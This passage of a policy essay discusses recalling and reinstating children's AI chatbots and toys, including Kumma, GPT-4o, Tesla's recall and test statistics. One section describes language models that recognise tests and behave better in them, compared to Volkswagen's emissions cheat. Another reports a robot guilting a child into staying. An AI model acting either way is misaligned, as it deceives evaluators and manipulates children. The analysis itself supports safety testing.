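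According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's platform, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

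Children's data were a central point of dispute. Two days before the announcement, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale. The company now says that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. It doesn't explain what will happen to those records, which might be the only evidence for families who have yet to complain.

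The models will still go to a new owner. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first find out how the company built them, because it may have used data it had no right to collect. Whatever the court decides, the case shows why a regulator's restriction should apply to the product and not only to its owner. Otherwise a new owner could bring back the feature, and a licensee could build the same hazard into another product. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain high safety standards, but it could drop that promise more easily than it could escape a regulator's order.

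### Age checks and the children they miss

A measure for minors protects only the children whom the operator recognises as minors. Character.AI planned to identify them by combining its own age-estimating software with outside tools such as Persona, which verifies identities, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER reported that the company's early estimates relied on which characters a user chose to talk to. This seems a weak signal, since adults and teenagers often like the same characters.

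SiliconANGLE put the affected group at about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million. Suppose that figure is the true number of minors, and that the software recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 1.8 million minors, miss 200,000, and restrict 900,000 adults, so one in three restricted accounts would belong to an adult. Those adults could prove their age with a document, but some would rather leave than hand one over. A stricter setting would catch more children but also wrongly restrict more adults, which gives the company a commercial reason not to use it.

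The software probably misses more of the teenagers who are very attached to a character, because they have the most reason to lie about their age, borrow a sibling's identity card or start a new account. The measure may therefore work best for the children who needed it least. After the restriction takes effect, the operator should have an outside tester open accounts as teenagers and report how many get through, since a count of restricted accounts doesn't show this.

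Bernstein argues that a platform should exclude minors by default and that failing to check ages would break the rules, whether or not a particular child got in. This gives companies a clear duty without requiring them to keep out every child, just as shops are not expected to stop every sixteen-year-old from buying cigarettes. But if a chatbot has a dangerous fault, such as giving detailed instructions for self-harm, it would be safer to correct it for everyone, since there is little reason to keep that behaviour for adults.

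A chatbot that recognises a user as a child may still give an unsafe answer. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, finding that it did not reliably recommend a hotline or professional to teenagers in crisis. The same article warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so a regulator that restricts one app should watch for a rise in complaints about rival apps in the following weeks.

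### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI learned how attached users could be to a model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

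On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models let people select a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people. Users again campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but this time OpenAI retired it.

If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1% of them would still be 800,000 people. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. This small, devoted group may also include many of the people who would find the change hardest.

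OpenAI explained the retirement by citing usage and better replacements, not safety, and its arrangements would have been too loose for a safety recall. Other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API. Business and education customers could keep it in customised chatbots until April 3, seven weeks longer than ordinary users, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets companies and schools keep some older models for a limited time. These exceptions make sense for customers who need to adapt their software, but if the model had been dangerous to children, the exceptions would have left it running in schools and possibly in companion apps.

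Existing conversations stayed in users' accounts, but a newer model now answered in them. A person could open a chat from the previous summer and get a reply in a noticeably different style. Being able to continue an old chat is convenient for someone drafting a report, but the change in style may upset someone who thought of the chatbot as a friend more than losing the chat would. OpenAI offered such people little help during the notice period beyond a choice of new settings.

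The episode also shows a conflict that any regulator would face. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says the model was known for a people-pleasing style, and that some users had become attached to it. That style, which a regulator might regard as the defect, was probably part of what those users wanted to keep. Although their objections are good evidence that withdrawal would hurt, they do little to show that the product was good for them. A regulator would need a better reason to restore a model than the day of customer complaints that was enough to bring this one back in August 2025.

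### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

Bernstein notes that adults have been greatly distressed when a new version changed their companion's personality. Her only source is a Replika forum on Reddit, where upset users are much more likely to post than contented ones. Better evidence comes from a study of the same app. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play, and many users found their companions suddenly cold. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt the companion they knew had gone, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

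In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in September 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief like that for a person, and some tried to recreate the same character on another app. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, so the study can't show how common severe grief is.

Both studies concerned adults. The nearest example for young children is Moxie, an $800 companion robot. When its maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing, parents learned that the robot would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Some posted videos of children crying. Embodied sent families a letter to help them explain the loss, and later worked on a way for owners to run the robot from their own computers. No study followed these children, so nobody knows how long most of them stayed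 upset.

Users' distress is a harm to plan for, and it affects how soon a regulator should act. In the earlier example of a two-week suspension, acting was justified when the chance of a defect exceeded one in seven. If good support for users halved the damage from a needless suspension, the threshold would fall to one in 13. Supporting users is kind, and it also lets a regulator act on weaker evidence.

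### Copies that nobody can call back

None of the measures for hosted services works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If OpenAI's flattering update had been to an open-weight model, the company could still have rolled back its own service, but it couldn't have changed copies running elsewhere. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute put this slightly too strongly when he said that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model.

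The developer of an open model can delete the file from its download page, publish a warning, release a corrected version and change the licence for future downloads. People who already have the file can ignore all of this, and some may have uploaded copies to other websites.

What a regulator can do depends on who runs the copy:

- **A companion app:** the operator controls the servers, so a regulator can order it to change or suspend the service. If 30 apps rented one model, the developer could correct all of them at once. If 30 apps have downloaded it, the regulator has to find and contact 30 operators.
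- **A toy with the model stored inside:** the maker can send an update over the internet if it built the toy to accept one. If it didn't, families have to return or destroy the toy, and the response will probably be as poor as in other recalls of cheap products.
- **A teenager's own computer:** there is no operator. A public warning to parents is about all that remains, and parents may not know the program is there.

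Operators should have to tell the regulator which model they use, so that it can find at least the first two groups. A fingerprint of the parameter file, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, would identify exact copies. Even slight retraining would change the code, so operators should also name the model they started from.

Nobody can undo a release of open weights, so the case for testing before release is stronger than for a hosted model. Children's apps may still have good reason to use open models, because a small operator with its own copy can freeze a version it has tested, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change it overnight.

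### Telling users about a silent fix

An operator can correct a chatbot without a family finding out, which isn't possible with a crib in a child's bedroom. Bernstein sees an advantage in remote fixes because users need not do anything to receive them, as with software recalls of cars. But a family may still need to know about the fault. A mother who has noticed her son eating less since April might connect it to his conversations if someone told her that the chatbot had been giving bad advice that month.

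OpenAI was more open about the flattering update than most companies would have been. It published two explanations within about a week, admitted that it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to announce such changes in future. But neither explanation describes any attempt to contact people who had received dangerous replies. A teenager who really had an eating disorder and got the kind of affirmations the tester got would have learned of the fault only from the news or a company blog.

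A reasonable rule would require operators to notify users directly whenever a fix corrects behaviour that has caused, or could easily have caused, serious harm to a child. If operators had to announce every edit, users would soon ignore the messages. The notice should go to everyone who used the faulty version and be more prominent for users whose conversations the operator's software had flagged. People without an account can see it when they next open the service. The operator should also add the fault to a public list, with the version number and the dates.

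A useful notice is short. It might say, "Between April 25 and 29, this chatbot sometimes encouraged people to eat too little. We have fixed it. If you talked to it about food or your weight, please talk to a doctor or an adult you trust. You can save or report the conversation here." The notice should also include a crisis number. It should state that the company is not admitting legal responsibility, because otherwise the company's lawyers will delay it.

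Parents also need to hear about a serious fault, but the message should describe the fault and not their child's conversations. A boy who had discussed his sexuality with a chatbot shouldn't lose his privacy because the operator broke a filter. If the child's account carries a note that a parent may be dangerous, the operator should not notify that parent and should offer the child another way to get help.

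### A procedure for suspending a chatbot

The operator can act fastest and should have the duty to act first. A regulator needs the power to order a suspension when the operator refuses or takes too long. If the FTC took on chatbots and the CPSC kept toys, Congress would have to give the FTC that power, and a state legislature could give its attorney general a similar one. Until then, an attorney general can sue for an injunction, a court order to stop.

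In an emergency, the time limits below would start when the operator confirms a serious danger to children or receives an order. These limits are suggestions, based mainly on what OpenAI managed in 2025.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The operator saves the running version, with its instructions and filters, and stops deleting relevant conversations |
| Within 12 hours | It reduces the danger with a filter or new instructions, or switches off the feature |
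| Within 48 hours | It completes the rollback or suspension and notifies users, parents and the regulator |
| Within 5 working days | If the company objects, a judge hears both sides and decides whether the order stays in force |
| After 14 days | The order ends unless the regulator has persuaded the judge to extend it |

To meet these limits, the operator should name a person who can suspend the service at any hour without asking the sales department, keep a tested earlier version ready to run, and write messages to users in advance. Developers that rent out models should have the same duties towards their customers. They should also tell a toy company why they are cutting off its access, so that it doesn't unknowingly carry the fault over to another model.

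Except in an emergency, the company would first have the ten days suggested earlier to respond to the evidence. If the hazard develops slowly, such as growing dependence on a character, gradually reducing time limits over about four weeks would be better than ending access suddenly. Character.AI's schedule is a reasonable starting point, and clinicians should be able to adjust its length once researchers have studied how children respond.

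Any order to suspend a chatbot restricts what people can read and write, and an official could misuse it against a company the government dislikes. The regulator should therefore identify the version and the danger in writing and use the mildest measure that will stop the harm, and a judge should review the order quickly. For example, a regulator worried about sexual role play with minors does not need to shut down a homework helper.

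Support should begin before the chatbot stops answering. The notice should come from the company, in words a twelve-year-old can follow, and should make clear that the child did nothing wrong. It shouldn't be in the character's voice unless child psychologists wrote it, since many companion apps try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Children should still be able to read and save their old conversations, except for parts that a clinician considers dangerous. A crisis link must stay on the screen, and for at least two weeks the operator should pay people to answer messages from distressed users.

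A small company may have no money left to support users after it withdraws a system, especially if the company closes. Regulators could require makers of companion apps to arrange this support in advance with an existing crisis service, much as some countries require travel companies to insure their customers' journey home.

Children who use conversational toys need a simpler explanation when the system is withdrawn. The manufacturer should tell parents first and give them a few sentences they can use to explain the change. The toy should then play a stored message, such as "I can't talk right now, but we can still play", so that a four-year-old doesn't think it stopped answering because she did something wrong.

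## Checking the correction and deciding when a product may return

A company that has corrected a product usually wants to sell it again soon, and somebody has to check whether the correction works. For talking toys, the best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It went off sale in November 2025 and returned about a week later.

### Kumma's week off the market

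The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys for its 2025 tests and got three to work properly. Murray and colleagues report that Kumma, a toy bear, had the weakest safeguards of the three. It suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In short chats about sex, drugs or violence, it tended to offer some information and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it was much less restrained. Once a researcher had raised a sexual topic, Kumma discussed it in graphic detail and introduced others the researcher hadn't mentioned.

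Kumma's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose another on a web page. When the testers switched to a model from Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to strike a match. The testers acknowledged that a child was unlikely to phrase questions as they had, and that the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next. Tests like these can show that a fault exists, but not how often a child would encounter it.

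PIRG published its results on November 13. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of all of them. On November 24 it announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*). Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reported that the news agency AFP had confirmed the bear was for sale again.

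FoloToy said it had strengthened its filters and added safety rules through its cloud system, but much of the improvement may have come from a newer model. Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the web page for choosing Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, and it was unclear which model the bear used by default.

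No outside organisation is known to have checked the correction before sales resumed. FoloToy told US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal that it worked with TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), the senators asked whether that company had ever tested an AI product, which tests it had carried out, and why the original safeguards had failed. They sent the letter 11 weeks after the bear returned to sale, but a regulator would have wanted those answers beforehand.

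PIRG checked the Kumma bear again, and Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported in December 2025 that the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. By then the bear had been back on sale for more than two weeks.

### What testers found a year later

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven chatbot toys. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The correction seems to have lasted a year, although FoloToy knew roughly what PIRG would ask. A good result for one model also doesn't cover other models an owner might be able to select.

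Alilo's plastic bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, did not improve enough. In December 2025, PIRG found that it brought up new sexual concepts on its own, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. Alilo said at the time that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. In the 2026 tests, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and gave directions for finding bleach, batteries and knives. The $120 GoLabs panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

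FoloToy and Alilo announced their reviews in almost the same words. Only one company's correction lasted, and a parent could not have told which from the statements.

Testers also found faults that a test limited to forbidden topics would have missed. In 2025 the Miko 3 robot sometimes protested when a researcher tried to leave, once replying that it would feel very sad. It did this less often in 2026, and parents could switch its chatbot off. The Ropet robotic pet took photographs unexpectedly, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker claims prevents this. The problems extend beyond a few toys. Common Sense Media's risk assessment in January 2026 found that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*.

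Shops reacted faster than regulators. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had criticised. By early December Amazon had widened its removals to at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Brands must now get Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares the new screening to what a shop might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

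Amazon now in effect decides which AI toys may return to its store. It can act within days and without a hearing. But in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Fairplay's Rachel Franz says it is unclear how Amazon will approve toys in future, and she wants the process made public. Without a published standard, neither Miko nor parents can know what approval requires. Miko points to its own safety benchmarks and to a kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate. COPPA is the American law on children's online privacy, so the certificate is mainly evidence about how the company handles data, not about what the robot tells a child.

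### When a software update is a recall

American car regulation has a more formal way to check a software fix. If an update corrects a safety defect, it counts as a recall even though no car goes to a garage. The maker files a public defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notifies owners and reports every quarter how many cars have received the fix. NHTSA can later open a recall query to investigate whether the fix was adequate.

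Tesla went through these steps with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA had reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, and focused on 322 of them. It also sent investigators to at least 35 Tesla crashes in which 17 people had died, AgriNews (2023) reported. The investigation combined crash analysis with research on drivers' behaviour and tests of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency concluded that Tesla's system for monitoring drivers was defective because it could lead to foreseeable misuse. Tesla disputed this but agreed to a recall in December 2023.

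Teslarati reported that the remedy included more prominent warnings, simpler controls and extra checks that the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to automatic steering. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. That is 98.8%, compared with a correction rate of about 6% for consumer-owned units in the CPSC's 2017 figures.

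A high completion rate doesn't show that the fix works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into Tesla's Autopilot recall because it doubted the remedy. At least 20 updated cars had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency covered the driver-monitoring camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

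The number of crashes is the weakest of these reasons. Two million cars will have some crashes after any update, and nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles were driven on Autopilot. The test with the covered camera is better evidence because it compares the product before and after the correction, though only in one situation. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion about the remedy.

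A regulator of chatbots could copy the public record and the power to reopen a case. The completion rate would be of little use, because a hosted chatbot can reach 100% in a day. New parental controls would have the same opt-in problem.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If a chatbot completes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. Statisticians call this common shortcut the rule of three.

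If a chatbot fails one test in 1,000 on average, its chance of passing any single test is 0.999, and its chance of passing 3,000 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. The number three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about minus three.

Kumma's worst answers came in long spoken conversations, so each test of a toy like it might take an hour. The table assumes a laboratory tests 100 identical toys at once, day and night. The last column uses the earlier example of a service that has 50,000 conversations a month about self-harm.

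| Failure rate the test rules out | Clean tests needed | Time with 100 toys | Dangerous answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 hours | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 days | One every two months |

For a toy that a few thousand families own, 3,000 clean tests may be a reasonable requirement. A popular assistant needs a much stricter one because it has many more conversations. Testing is also easier for its operator, because software can type to a chatbot far faster than a person can talk to a toy.

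If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The company would then need roughly 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 1,000. If the failure was serious, it would be better to correct it and start a new run.

The company must also disclose every test run. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 1,000 tests on average and the company changes nothing. The chatbot has only a 5% chance of completing a run of 3,000 tests without a failure. But if the company can repeat the run and report only the best result, it has about an even chance of getting a run with no failures within 14 attempts.

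### Why a clean result can mislead

The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 scripts 100 times each produces 3,000 tests, but they mostly show how the product handles those 30 scripts. If one kind of conversation in 50 reliably sets off a fault, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 30 scripts is of that kind.

Children also behave in ways that a script's author doesn't foresee. They mumble, change the subject, repeat a joke 20 times and come back the next day. In PIRG's 2025 tests, the Miko 3 robot sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. This happened even when the testers set the user's age to five. Testing the robot by typing to its language model would have missed the fault, because the error came from the speech recognition.

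The difference grows over time. After three months, a companion app may have stored hundreds of notes about a girl, all of which can affect its next reply. A test that starts with an empty memory examines the app only as it was on her first day. A toy with little memory is easier to test. In 2025, Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it less interesting to talk to but limited how far a conversation could drift.

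Some language models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave better in the test. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. A language model can do this without anyone intending it. It may have been trained on many texts about AI testing, and tests often look artificial, for example when a new user brings up knives in the second sentence.

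If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result may be nearly uninformative. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but recognises half of them as tests. Only the other 1,500 are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the limit is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the results provide no evidence about how it treats children.

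Besides using ordinary accounts, testers can make tests harder for the model to recognize by basing their scripts on real conversations, with names removed and the families' consent. They can also mix test conversations with real ones and check whether the model can tell them apart. If it can, the regulator should give more weight to what happens after release.

### Bringing a product back in stages

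Testers should first repeat the conversations that led to the withdrawal. A company can pass this check by blocking a few phrases, so testers also need to try new conversations on the same and related subjects.

The next test is a set of long simulated conversations, in which a language model plays a child who talks to the product for 20 minutes a day over 60 simulated days, with the product's memory switched on. The simulated children should differ in age and mood, and psychologists should compare their messages with those of real children. Simulating 3,000 of these relationships would take 180,000 sessions, which is feasible only with software. The test should compare replies from the first week with those from the last. If dangerous replies become more common over time, the correction has the same weakness as the filters in Alilo's bunny.

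If the product passes, the operator could offer it to a small group of children whose parents have agreed, then to a larger group, and finally to everyone. Before each stage, it should set limits that would stop the release, such as a certain rate of bad replies or complaints. Starting with adult volunteers would catch some faults without involving children, but adults' conversations are a poor guide to children's.

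Staged release is better at finding common faults than rare ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users of all ages have conversations with signs of suicidal planning each week. At that rate, if 10,000 children use a corrected app for two weeks, the operator will see about 30 such conversations. A fault that appears in one of every 1,000 of these conversations would have about a 3% chance of showing up. In the same two weeks, the operator could easily tell whether the new version flatters users more or keeps them up later at night. A release to a few thousand children can't replace the simulated tests, and it would be wrong to use one to look for a danger that those tests could have found first.

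Monitoring has to continue after the full return. The operator could send the regulator figures on bad replies after 30 days, 90 days and a year. Reviewers could check a random sample of conversations as well as the flagged ones. Nearly a year passed between PIRG's two published tests of the Alilo bunny, and a check in between might have shown much sooner that the fix was inadequate.

Any approval should apply to a particular version. If FoloToy lets parents choose between five models, testers need to check all five, or the company should remove any they haven't checked. Automated tests could run after every edit to the hidden instructions or filters, and a new model should go through the full procedure again. Operators will object that this slows down safety fixes, so an urgent fix could go out first and be tested within a few days.

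### Who should decide

The company, an outside auditor or a regulator could decide when a product may return. The times below are rough estimates that assume the company has finished its correction.

| Who decides | Time | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company certifies the fix | Days | It knows the product and can act at once | It profits from a favourable answer | Minor faults, such as a usage reminder that stopped appearing |
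| An outside auditor confirms it | Weeks | It can see internal records and run its own tests | The company usually chooses and pays it | Most suspensions |
| A regulator approves the return | Weeks to months | It can refuse, and it has no stake in sales | Few staff, delay and political pressure | Deaths, serious injuries and repeated failures |

The makers of Kumma and the Alilo bunny each decided when their own product could return. Kumma's later results show that this can turn out well, but the outcome depended on a company under pressure from OpenAI, senators and the press. The maker of an obscure toy would not face that pressure.

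An auditor is a reasonable default if the rules specify what it must test. FoloToy's reference to TÜV Rheinland shows the danger of leaving this open, since a laboratory could inspect a bear's battery and seams without testing what it says. The company would still pay for the audit, but the regulator could set the allowed failure rate and the length of the test conversations, assign the auditor from an approved list, and publish a summary of the results.

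California's SB 1119 provides for audits but doesn't connect them to a product's return. The Assembly committee's July analysis describes a version with yearly audits, starting 180 days after the Attorney General adopted rules for them. The signed law spaces audits two years apart, so if an operator passed one and had to correct a dangerous fault a month later, the next audit could be almost two years away. The legislature could require an extra audit, limited to the correction, before a withdrawn feature returns. The auditor's signature under penalty of perjury would be particularly useful in this extra audit because it would apply to a specific claim that others can check.

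Bernstein wants companies to prove that their products are safe before putting them back on the market. But even tests that find no failures can show only that certain failures are probably rarer than some limit. The regulator should therefore say in advance which failures matter and what limit applies, and the proof should address the reason for the withdrawal. An operator whose filter broke should have to show that dangerous replies are now rare, but should not have to settle whether AI companions harm friendships. An operator that withdrew a feature because children had become dependent on it has a harder task, and a few days of tests won't be enough.

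Two states have banned certain AI toys until a fixed date, rather than until a product passes a safety test. California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027. New York's law, which takes effect on February 22, 2027, bans certain toys for children aged 12 and under for five years. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's bill, described it as a pause to get the protections right. A pause gives officials time to write a standard, which makes sense while so few companies can show that their toys are safe. But a company that produces strong evidence of safety in 2028 will still have to wait for the bans to end, and if nobody has written a standard by then, unsafe toys can return to sale along with safe ones.
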